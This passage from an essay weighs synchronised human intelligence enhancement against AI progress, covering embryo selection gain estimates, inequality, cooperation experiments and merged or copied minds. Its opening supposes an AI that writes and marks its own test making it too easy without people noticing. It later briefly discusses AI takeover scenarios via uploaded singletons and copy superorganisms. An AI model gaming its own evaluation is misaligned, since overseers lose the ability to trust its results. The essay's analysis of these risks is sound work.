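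The AI also writes and marks the test, and people less intelligent than the AI might not notice if it made the test too easy. It is unclear whose intelligence the AI has to raise. If it must enhance all eight billion people, one person can halt the process by refusing, unless the AI enhances that person by force. If a few thousand volunteers are enough, they will be superintelligent compared with the rest of humanity.

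Cortese admits that software is easier to modify than brains. An AI can improve itself by working out what to change and rewriting a file, but improving a brain also requires a physical way to make the change. Cortese thinks people would have to go slowly too, because rearranging too many connections in a brain at once could break the continuity between a person's past and future self. An AI has no evolved fear of such a break.

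Suppose the AI takes two weeks to make an increment and people take a year to catch up. A rival AI without the rule would make 26 increments in that year. If people could catch up only by having more intelligent children, which takes about 20 years, the rival would make 520. One developer who left out the rule would therefore defeat the plan, so somebody has to stop all such developers. Cortese discusses treaties that would regulate seed AI like weapons of mass destruction, but thinks they would work less well than nuclear treaties because the builders of a seed AI might become too powerful to punish. He suggests combining them with surveillance like the AI Nanny's to catch developers before they finish. He treats these measures as alternatives to his proposal, although it seems to need them.

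His own remedy for the difference in speed is gradual mind uploading, in which computer simulations replace the parts of a person's brain one at a time. Once the whole brain was software, its owner could edit it as easily as an AI edits itself. People could then keep up with AI, but only after somebody had learned to simulate a human brain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A said that mapping the brain's connections was not the main obstacle, because researchers would still have to reproduce what the neurons do. The commenter also thought uploading much riskier than most other forms of enhancement.

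### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the method closest to ordinary medical practice. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and tests a few cells from each embryo. It then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. The parents have the embryo with the best score implanted.

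The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain = selection intensity × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

Selection intensity is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used 7.5 IQ points for the spread, which is the standard deviation of genetic differences among siblings. The same figure follows if genes account for half the variation in IQ and half of this genetic variation occurs within families. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the spread is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and these genetic differences.

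With a perfect predictor, the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) attributes this figure to Shulman and Bostrom's table and compares it to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

Real predictors are less accurate, and testing them on unrelated people can make them look better than they are. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off groups. Embryos from the same parents don't differ in this way, so researchers have to check whether a score can tell siblings apart.

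*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) did this with a new score, using 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large medical database, and 736 American pairs. After a correction for unreliable tests, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations in intelligence within families, or 6.7 IQ points. Siblings' scores should vary about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people, so one standard deviation among siblings corresponds to about 4.75 points. Dividing this by 7.5 gives an accuracy of 0.63.

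| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the 2026 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |

The last column shows considerable progress. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be only about 2.5 points above average. But the new score is part of a commercial product, and its makers withheld details of how they built it, so nobody else can fully check its accuracy. In the post *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, RiotIQ connects the study to Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. The gain from ten embryos also falls from 7.3 to 5.8 points without the correction for unreliable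 tests.

The loss of embryos matters more. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016 would add about 3 IQ points. When he modelled two groups of real IVF patients, whose best embryo might not survive freezing or might fail to implant, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Since the gain rises in proportion to the predictor's accuracy, the 2026 predictor would have given those patients between 1 and 1.7 points. Younger couples would probably have more embryos and gain more. But couples who use IVF only to select embryos take on its medical risks, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth, and the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns that they reduce their chances of having a healthy baby.

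All these gains are predictions. Researchers have shown that the score helps predict which of two siblings will do better on a test, but they haven't compared selected children with a control group. Gwern dates the first birth after selection on several traits to 2020, so the oldest such child is about six. Height gives some idea of what to expect. *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, in Science News, reports that the child predicted from DNA to be the tallest was the tallest in only seven of 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

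The companies are more confident. *How to Make Superbabies* says that the company Heliospect could raise a future child's IQ by 3 to 7 points. The formula makes that gain plausible for couples with enough embryos, but it doesn't show that any customer has achieved it. Live Science (2026) notes that experts have not agreed how accurate a score must be before clinics should use it, and that little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their services. Francesca Forzano of the European Society of Human Genetics goes further in BioEdge (2025), saying there is no evidence that scores for disease risk help a couple to choose between embryos, because people in the same family vary too little. For intelligence, this seems too pessimistic if the 2026 results hold up.

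### Twenty years of births

Roughly 130 million people are born each year. If that continues for 20 years, 2.6 billion people will be born, and the world population will then be about 9.5 billion. The table shows what would happen if parents began using the 2026 predictor now, each with ten embryos and no losses. It leaves out deaths among the children, which would lower the figures slightly.

| Share of births with selection | Enhanced people after 20 years | Share of humanity | Rise in average IQ |
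|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 million | 0.3% | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 260 million | 2.7% | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 2.6 billion | 27% | 2 points |

Gwern doubts that uptake of embryo selection could ever exceed about ten percent, even in the United States, because it requires IVF. Public opinion is also against it for now. Polls quoted in *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for effective altruists, found that between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that public opinion was similarly against IVF until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

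Even universal selection would raise IQ more slowly than ordinary social change has. *SRG 4*, a discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says measured IQ rose about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. At that rate, whole populations gained six points in 20 years, three times the gain in the bottom row of the table, and adults gained as well as babies.

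The effect could build up over generations. If each generation gained 7.3 points and had children at 30, a rise of 45 points (three standard deviations) would take about six generations, or 180 years. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in a complementary technology that would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm.

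### Stronger methods

With eggs made from stem cells, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of about five. But the table of gains shows that going from ten embryos to a hundred adds less than five points with the 2026 predictor.

Iterated embryo selection would avoid these diminishing returns. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, cross these to make more embryos, and repeat. Each round would take about six months, so twelve generations would take about six years. Gwern thought this could produce almost arbitrarily large gains, but that it was more than ten years away and would cost between a million and a hundred million dollars. Clinics could spread that cost over many children, but the children would then be more closely related to one another than to the parents who raised them, which might deter parents. A laboratory would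 also need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and so of any descendants. In his notes on editing, Gwern found that one of the most powerful variants then known was worth about half an IQ point. Half of all copies were already the better version, so editing without testing first would gain only a quarter of a point on average. Gaining 45 points would take 90 successful edits at half a point each, and most variants have smaller effects. Researchers often don't know which variant in a region of DNA causes the effect, and every edit risks damaging something else. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Anomaly, of Herasight, saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

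Opinions about the future of these methods differ widely. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought that reproductive genetics was very likely to raise intelligence by two standard deviations and fairly likely to raise it by three to six. He wrote that the main doubt was whether the benefits of many favourable genes would level off when one person had them all. This doubt is serious because researchers estimate the effects of variants from people who have an ordinary mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones, and no one has ever had nearly all the favourable ones.

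None of these methods helps people who are already alive. Editing adults' genes would, but kman, a writer who had co-written a proposal for it, said in the same discussion that he now considered the proposal "very overly optimistic". Adult gene editing would need major breakthroughs, both in editing and in getting the editing tools into the brain. Another participant added that many of the genes probably have their effect in childhood. By adulthood the brain has already pruned its long-range connections and fixed many others in place, so changing the genes then might achieve little.

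Brain–computer interfaces mainly help paralysed people communicate or control a computer. Participants in the discussion suggested that future devices might link several brains together, add long-range connections within one brain, or attach extra lab-grown brain tissue, but the person who listed these ideas wasn't optimistic about them. Drugs are much easier to distribute. Stimulants can help tired or inattentive people concentrate, but no drug is known to cause a large and lasting rise in general intelligence.

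The enhancement methods with the best evidence work only on embryos, so they are unsuitable for raising everyone's intelligence at the same time. Methods that could reach everyone within a few years have small effects or haven't been shown to work.

### Older and younger people

If every baby in the world were enhanced equally, people born before the programme would still fall behind, and so might the first enhanced babies. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, compares enhancements to mobile phones. If the technology keeps improving quickly, each cohort will be more capable than the one before it, and people will be at their peak for only two or three years in their early twenties before younger rivals overtake them. They will then spend most of their lives obsolete, in what he calls an "enhanced rat race".

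People can't replace an enhancement they received as embryos the way they replace a phone. Some implants may also be hard to update. Doctors prefer to fit cochlear implants in deaf children very early, while the brain can still learn to interpret the signals, and other neural implants might have to go in equally young. Surgery can also leave scars that rule out a later device. An outdated implant might even leave its owner worse off than someone who was never enhanced. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant connected him to the internet, and whose implant stops working after the manufacturer goes out of business.

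Parents who waited for better technology would have a child who started with better abilities, but other parents could wait even longer. A government could try to prevent these gaps by paying for everyone's enhancements, but it would have to update the whole population every few years.

Sparrow limits the argument to enhancements that improve about as fast as consumer electronics. If improvement took decades, he thinks the result would resemble ordinary ageing, and people might accept it. If it accelerated into a singularity, nobody could say what would happen.

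Embryo selection has so far been on the slow side of this range. Between 2016 and 2026, the predicted gain from choosing among ten embryos rose from about 3 points to 7.3. Someone selected in 2026 would have an average advantage of about four points over someone selected ten years earlier, which is far less than the usual difference between two people. The gain can't rise much further, since a perfect predictor would give 11.5. Iterated selection or large-scale editing could improve much faster. If one method gave babies 15 extra points and a better one gave them 45 five years later, the older group would be unable to compete with the younger one soon after reaching adulthood.

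A gap between generations might be less dangerous politically than other gaps, because it would run through every country and nearly every family. The young would have little reason to conquer their own parents. But Sparrow points out that more capable people can have legitimate reasons to leave others out. Adults can't enjoy a game of bridge if they have to include a small child, and the young could have similar reasons to exclude their elders from work or politics. An older majority might keep its votes but no longer understand what was being decided.

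### Rich and poor

In 2016, Gwern estimated that embryo selection would cost a couple already having IVF an extra $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, or $2,500 for five embryos. Doing this for 130 million births a year would cost $325 billion annually, before paying for 130 million successful rounds of IVF. Rich countries could afford it, but many countries lack the clinics.

The difference in averages would be small at first, but it could have a large effect at the top of the distribution. Suppose that 10 percent of births in one generation get the 7.3-point gain, and that IQ otherwise keeps its usual distribution. The selected tenth would then make up about a third of the people with IQs above 145. If a stronger method gave 30 points to only 1 percent of births, that group would make up more than half of them. Gwern similarly expected that if only the couples who already use IVF selected among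 hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation.

Benefits would vary with ancestry as well as price, because researchers built the current scores mainly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and the scores work less well for others. The 2026 study found that its score kept about 66 percent of its strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people. If the score weakened by the same proportions between siblings, the best of ten embryos would gain 4.8 points among African Americans and 4.3 among East Asian Americans, instead of 7.3. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that a score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, 5 percent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Children would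 therefore benefit unequally even if every clinic in the world had the same test. Larger studies in Africa and Asia could reduce this inequality, but they would have to come before the enhancement programme.

States could also start at different times. If one country began iterated selection in 2035 and the rest followed in 2050, its first enhanced scientists would have no foreign equals for 15 years. By the time other countries saw what those scientists could do, it would be too late to catch up by raising enhanced children of their own. A latecomer would have to buy the technology, recruit people from abroad or stop the leader, much like a state that was behind in AI.

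Sparrow doubts that competition would end even if enhancement became cheaper, as technology usually does, and enhanced people shared what they produced. He notes that wealthy Californians already live far longer than poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, and that too few people in California care about this to do much about it. Moral enhancement might make people more generous, but it would have to be nearly universal, since those who accepted it could lose out to those who refused.

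### Humans and AI

AI is the hardest competitor for humans to keep up with because it doesn't take 20 years to mature. A child conceived today would be about three if superintelligence arrived in 2030, and about 13 if the AI Futures Project's deal delayed it until 2040. Genetic enhancement could help humanity prepare for superintelligence only if something delayed AI for much longer.

One commenter wanted to use that time to raise human intelligence. Under the project's announcement, this person asked Kokotajlo why Plan S, the option of stopping AI development, didn't include doing so. The commenter argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people would never have noticed the danger of superintelligence, even if they somehow managed to build it. If it were three standard deviations higher, they would probably see options nobody can see today. The commenter also thought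 that solving alignment might be as far beyond present abilities as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks.

Kokotajlo had assumed that the commenter meant a small group of very gifted children. He agreed that raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations would matter much more, but he thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60 years under a strict, century-long global ban on AI. Most people now find the idea strange or abhorrent, so either governments would have to require it or cultures would have to change. He expected cultures to change only after the first enhanced children had grown up, which put the earliest possible date about 40 years away.

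Arithmetic supports him. If every newborn gained a full 45 points starting tomorrow, with no failures or refusals, people born since then would make up about 40 percent of humanity after 30 years, and the average would have risen by about 18 points. After 60 years, it would have risen by about 34. The average gain could reach the full 45 only when nearly everyone alive today had died.

This shows that enhancing the whole population by birth is slow, but the commenter's argument doesn't depend on enhancing everyone. A few thousand people far more capable than any living scientist might be enough to solve alignment or to find a better way of delaying superintelligence. Such a group could exist much sooner, but it is the kind of group that synchronised enhancement is supposed to prevent.

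Kokotajlo's other objection was that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster. He noted that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are already highly intelligent, which suggests to him that intelligence is correlated with racing to build superintelligence. This is weak evidence about what intelligence makes people want, because AI companies select for intelligence and would employ many intelligent people even if most intelligent people opposed the race. His point about speed is stronger, since even a small minority of enhanced people who wanted to build superintelligence would be better at it than today's researchers and would need less time. He also worried that flawed brain implants could make people slightly insane, so that a million users might be working on superintelligence in their basements while scientists tried to make the implants safer.

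The commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers and that good governance could reduce the risk. Even if more intelligent people did agree on this, somebody would still need the power to find the racers and make them stop.

The commenter also suggested uploading some intelligent and wise people, running their minds at high speed, and trusting them to turn themselves into an entity that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Everyone else could follow as the uploading technology spread. This would avoid waiting for a new generation, and it might work if the chosen people were as wise as hoped. But until the others caught up, the world would live under something very like the "transcending upload" on Bostrom's list of possible singletons.

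## Whether more intelligent people would form one order

If synchronised enhancement made everyone far more intelligent at about the same pace, the world would still have nearly 200 states with their own armies, courts and taxes. Equal intelligence would make it harder for anyone to create a singleton by force, but it would not give people a reason to agree to one.

An upstream country might want to dam a river while a downstream country objects. They may disagree about how much water the dam would hold back, which better science could settle. Or they may agree about the water but disagree about whether cheap electricity matters more than an old way of farming. They could also keep their different values and make a deal. If the dam is worth 100 to the upstream country and costs the downstream country 60, paying the downstream country 80 leaves each 20 better off.

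More intelligence might help people agree on facts, agree on values or bargain better, and each would affect world order differently. People who agree on all the facts can still have opposite aims. If everyone came to share the same values, Bostrom would count them as a singleton. People who only became better at bargaining would remain separate parties, though with many contracts between them.

### Agreeing about facts

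The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't "agree to disagree" if they start from the same assumptions and their current beliefs are common knowledge between them. If one engineer puts the chance of a ruined harvest at 70 percent and another puts it at 30, each has reason to think the other has seen evidence they haven't. They should keep adjusting their estimates until the numbers match.

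Enhancement might make people more rational, but it wouldn't give them the same starting assumptions or make them honest. The downstream government will get more compensation if it exaggerates the harm, and a more intelligent government could exaggerate more convincingly.

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce describes a stranger difficulty in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He expects people to edit their own genes with the help of AI until they become superintelligent, and he thinks they will discover kinds of experience that differ from ours as much as sight differs from hearing. In his example, everyone in a tribe is blind from birth, and one of them takes a drug that makes him see. He is rightly convinced that the experience is important, but he can't explain it to the others, however rational they are. Pearce says Aumann's theorem doesn't help here. If groups enhanced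 themselves in different ways, they could be equally intelligent and still understand one another less well than people do now.

There is also evidence that people use their reasoning to defend their side. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented study of a skin cream. The rash improved in 223 patients who used the cream and got worse in 75. Among those who didn't use it, the rash improved in 107 and got worse in 21. That means 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, but many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works.

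More numerate participants were better at this problem. The researchers gave other participants the same kind of table but said it showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that did or didn't ban carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this difference was larger among the more numerate. Kahan proposed that people who are good with numbers check an unwelcome result more carefully and accept a welcome one at a glance.

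Later studies cast doubt on the effect of numeracy. Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, meaning that they had committed themselves to a method and analysis beforehand, and they did not find that more numerate people were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. It would therefore be rash to claim that intelligence drives people apart. But these results aren't good news for convergence either, because if numeracy has no effect on political bias, it doesn't reduce it. (Numeracy is also only one part of intelligence.)

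### Agreeing about values

People who expect values to converge often rely on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If ethics is like mathematics, where people from hostile countries agree about prime numbers, then people who reason better should make fewer moral mistakes and end up with more similar views. But for values to converge, intelligence must also help people find moral truths. People who find them must then care enough to act on them, and many people who already believe they should give more to charity don't do so.

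Philosophers are able people who spend whole careers on such questions, and they have not converged. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards its denial. Support for the main theories of right and wrong was split fairly evenly between those based on duties, consequences and character. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of several rival theories agree, so that their defenders are climbing the same mountain on different sides. He may be right, but few of those defenders seem to agree yet. Someone could reply that philosophers aren't intelligent enough to reach agreement. Nobody can refute this in advance, but it gives us little reason to expect that more intelligent people would agree.

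Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* gives a reason to doubt that intelligence by itself would produce agreement. Its orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant mind could in principle care only about counting grains of sand. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that enhanced humans would disagree. They would start with human motives, such as love of their children and fear of death, and might stay much more alike than a random selection of possible minds.

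Even people with identical motives might not form one order. Kant mentions a story in which King Francis I of France claimed to be in perfect harmony with the Emperor Charles V because both wanted Milan. Two parents who each put their own child first act on the same principle but may still compete for the last place at a school. To become one agency, people would have to want the same outcome for the world, which is much more than wanting the same kind of thing for themselves.

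Pearce answers that favouring yourself is an intellectual mistake. He says IQ tests measure only mathematical, verbal and rule-following ability, and leave out the ability to understand other minds, which he considers essential to our species' success. In his view, what it is like to be you is as much a fact about the world as the mass of an electron, so someone who can't grasp it lacks real knowledge. He calls a mind without such gaps a "full-spectrum superintelligence".

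He then argues that such a mind would care about others. Pain makes you want to pull your hand out of a fire without needing a moral theory, and a mind that represented everyone's pain as fully as its own would want all of it to stop. The nearest existing example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel the touch or pain they see someone else experience. Pearce thinks a more developed version would make it impossible to hurt others wantonly.

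Pearce acknowledges the objection that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know perfectly well that their victims suffer. He replies that they know it only superficially, and that anyone who thinks another person's agony doesn't matter has not fully represented it. This protects the argument but makes it partly a matter of definition, because nobody counts as fully understanding suffering until they care about it. It remains unclear whether any practical form of enhancement would produce such understanding. On Pearce's own account, choosing embryos by their predicted IQ would not, because IQ tests leave out the relevant ability. Giving everyone something like mirror-touch synaesthesia would be closer to moral enhancement than to raising intelligence.

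Feeling other people's pain also doesn't guarantee that you will help them. A nurse who felt every patient's pain might work tirelessly to relieve it, or might leave the ward. Pearce warns that if people could read one another's minds today, most personal relationships would probably collapse, because so many private thoughts are unkind. He also grants that although everyone seeks happiness, they don't necessarily seek it for everyone else, and gives Genghis Khan as an example.

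Even if everyone became perfectly empathetic, they could still disagree about what to do. Pearce points out that a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would consider the job finished once suffering had ended. A classical utilitarian, who also wants to increase happiness, might feel obliged to convert all the matter within reach into a substance optimised for bliss. Pearce says it is an open question whether a few extremely intense experiences would be better than a great many small ones. Two civilisations with different answers would have reason to quarrel over how to use the galaxy, however well they understood each other.

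People who had refused enhancement might not like what the others agreed on. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to remain in their present form, since we kill so many animals. He suggests that it might turn your matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". He is confident that it would not hurt you by neglect or design, but he doesn't say whether it would ask you first. So even if some people come to share the same values voluntarily, the result can still be coercion for everyone else.

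Pearce doesn't expect any of this soon. He thinks messy political compromise will probably be unavoidable for centuries, partly because many religious and traditional people won't want biological enhancement for themselves or their children.

### Learning to cooperate

The evidence for better bargaining is stronger than the evidence for shared values. Most of it comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, with yours first:

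| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

In a single round, defecting always earns you more points. But in the main version of the experiment, there was a 75 percent chance after each round that you would play another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the match. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you get 50 points in the first round and then 25 per round for an average of three more rounds, or 125 in total.

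More generally, let w be how much you care about the next round compared with this one, taking into account the chance that it never happens. Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection if:

48 / (1 − w) ≥ 50 + 25w / (1 − w)

This simplifies to w ≥ 0.08, so even a fairly impatient person should cooperate with such a partner. If the reward for betraying a cooperative partner were 100 instead of 50, w would have to be at least 0.69. Someone who valued the next round's points as much as this round's would have a w of 0.75 and would still cooperate, while someone who valued them half as much would have a w of about 0.38 and would cheat. More patient people are therefore more trustworthy, even if they are no kinder.

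Proto and his co-authors tested students at the University of Warwick on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal reasoning test. On a later day, they put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others without telling the students why. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and students played each match with a new random partner. The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated between 80 and 90 percent of the time, and the low scorers about 40 percent. The whole study, which included other games and sessions sorted by personality, had 792 participants.

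The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. The difference in cooperation came largely from low scorers' mistakes. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect to gain two points, even though they lost more later. These lapses provoked retaliation, and cooperation broke down. High scorers were at least as quick to punish a partner who defected.

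Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. In games where breaking an established agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups kept to their agreements about equally well. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percent more in the first round, but the difference later became small, so agreeableness did less than intelligence to keep people cooperating.

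Intelligent players did not always cooperate. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, cooperation was mostly low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose your partner will either always defect or cooperate until you defect. Starting with cooperation loses you 13 points if your partner always defects, whatever the chance of another round. If your partner would have cooperated, it gains you 67 points when that chance is 75 percent but only 21 when it is 50 percent. Cooperation is therefore worth trying in the longer game if you think at least 16 percent of people will return it, but in the shorter game only if you think at least 38 percent will.

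Earlier evidence points in the same direction. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This comparison between universities is weaker evidence than an experiment, because universities with different average scores also differ in other ways. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that the average Raven score of a pair of players helped predict whether both would cooperate. High scorers were also more likely to return cooperation in the second round.

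Uneven enhancement might remove some of these benefits. Low scorers at Warwick cooperated more in mixed groups, but nobody there knew how their partner had scored. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told some players whether their partner had scored higher or lower than they had. High scorers then trusted low scorers less and cooperated less, so low scorers more often cooperated while their partner defected.

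Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which players had to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. When the better outcome paid 48 and the worse one 25, high scorers who knew they were facing a low scorer tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the worse outcome paid only 12, telling people about the scores no longer significantly disrupted coordination, perhaps because low scorers had more reason to resist. Enhanced people could surely recognise the unenhanced, so they might be worse partners to them than the averages from anonymous games suggest.

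### How far the results reach

All these experiments compare people within the normal human range of intelligence, mostly students. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about Jones's study, points out that even the differences between universities cover only part of that range. Nobody has tested groups of people 45 IQ points above today's average, let alone superintelligent ones. Jones's trend can't continue indefinitely, because the cooperation rate can't exceed 100 percent. If intelligence helps mainly by preventing mistakes, further increases will also stop helping in a simple game once players no longer make any.

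Real politics would become more complicated as people became more intelligent. The players at Warwick couldn't hide a defection, invent a new move, change the payoffs or attack each other. Enhanced people could design better inspections but also better ways of evading them, and it is unclear which would improve faster. The experiments give some reason to expect enhanced people to keep agreements that are in their long-term interest, provided they can see whether others are keeping them.

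Better bargainers would still miss some good deals. In the dam example, both sides gain from any payment between 60 and 100, but each has a reason to misstate its own figure. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal between two parties who know only their own values and are free to refuse, unless an outsider subsidises them. Their proof already assumes perfectly rational bargainers, so more intelligence would not remove the problem. Making secrets harder to keep might remove it. Taking away the right to refuse might too, but the deal would then no longer be voluntary.

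### Why cooperation is not yet a singleton

In the repeated game, cooperation lasts because each player could defect and both know it, whereas a singleton could stop anyone who tried. If 200 well-armed states kept every treaty because each feared the others' response, the world might be peaceful and prosperous, but it would still be multipolar. No agency would set taxes for everyone or decide who owned a newly discovered asteroid. The states would settle each question separately, and any state could later reverse its decision.

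Having to cooperate in large numbers would push more intelligent people some way towards a common authority. With two players, each knows whom to punish if the other defects, but if one of 200 states secretly breaks a treaty, the others have to find out which one did it, agree on a penalty and share the burden of imposing it. They might set up inspectors and then a court with the power to enforce its decisions, for agreements about AI as for other treaties, and this would bring them closer to a singleton. But they could stop at inspectors if these worked well enough, and the better people became at voluntary cooperation, the less they would need a world state.

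The strongest reason for intelligent people to go further is that some betrayals can't be punished. If a state gained a decisive strategic advantage by cheating, the others could not retaliate in later rounds. Suppose it then received 60 points in every round for ever, compared with 48 under cooperation. Patience would no longer protect the others, because a patient state would give more weight to the extra points in later rounds. Farsighted people might see this coming and consent to a common enforcer while they were still roughly equal.

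More intelligent people might also see how dangerous a common enforcer would be. Bostrom allows that if the costs and risks of creating a singleton outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely. More intelligent people could therefore agree unanimously not to form one. Someone who expects enhancement to lead to a singleton has to explain why enhanced people would judge the benefits to outweigh the risks, as well as why they would be able to cooperate.

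### Merged and copied minds

People might become one agency more literally by joining their minds. *Coalescing Minds*, a 2012 paper by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, describes how this could happen. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, after which each half can act partly independently. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse, with artificial connections between two or more people's brains. The connections might run through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with a brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. At first, the link might only improve communication. People might later share memories, and eventually the boundary between their minds might disappear.

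Pearce thinks that no amount of linking between separate, skull-bound minds would turn them into a single subject of experience. He suspects that the unity of consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is not a mainstream view. But a singleton needs only to make decisions as one agent, so a group of linked people who always reached the same decision would be an agency in Bostrom's sense whether or not they shared a single stream of consciousness.

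Merging minds would avoid the problems of bargaining, because a single mind has no need to bluff itself, but it would also make consent hard to withdraw. Suppose that Anna and Ben link their brains and share every memory for 20 years. If the part of the merged mind that was once Anna has doubts, the whole mind may experience them as its own passing doubts and dismiss them. Cutting the link would leave two damaged people, each missing skills and memories that the other's brain had stored, and wouldn't bring back the Anna of 20 years ago. They might have been free to refuse at the start, but if merged groups were much more productive than individuals, refusing could have meant falling behind those who merged.

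Copying minds is another way to get very close cooperation. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considers what would happen if people could copy uploaded minds cheaply. Copies of the same person would begin with the same memories and aims. He argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. He thinks such groups could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but that their greater power and unity could also increase the risk that they override human values.

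Copies would gradually diverge, as identical twins do. A superorganism could prevent this by regularly deleting its members and restarting them from a saved version. Suppose an inspector agrees on Sunday evening to work for the group, which starts 1,000 copies of her every Monday morning. By Thursday, some have changed their minds. On Friday night, the group deletes all 1,000, and the following Monday it starts 1,000 more from the saved version that agreed. Every copy formally consents when it begins work, but any copy that later refuses is deleted within the week.

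A superorganism would be a singleton only if it controlled or outlasted its rivals. Two superorganisms could go to war as states do, with soldiers who never deserted. If one did come to control the world, it would be truly united, but only because its members were copies of one person. The hope behind synchronised enhancement was that billions of different people would come to agree, and a world run by these copies would reach agreement by leaving nearly everyone out.

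Merged and copied minds could keep some right to leave. A group might store an unmerged version of each member and wake it every few years to ask whether the arrangement should continue. The group would also have to guarantee anyone who said no a body or a computer, and enough resources to live on. The stored version would find it hard to judge a mind much more capable than itself, and the group would have to obey its answer even if it considered the answer foolish.

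## What prohibitions and mandates on enhancement would have to do

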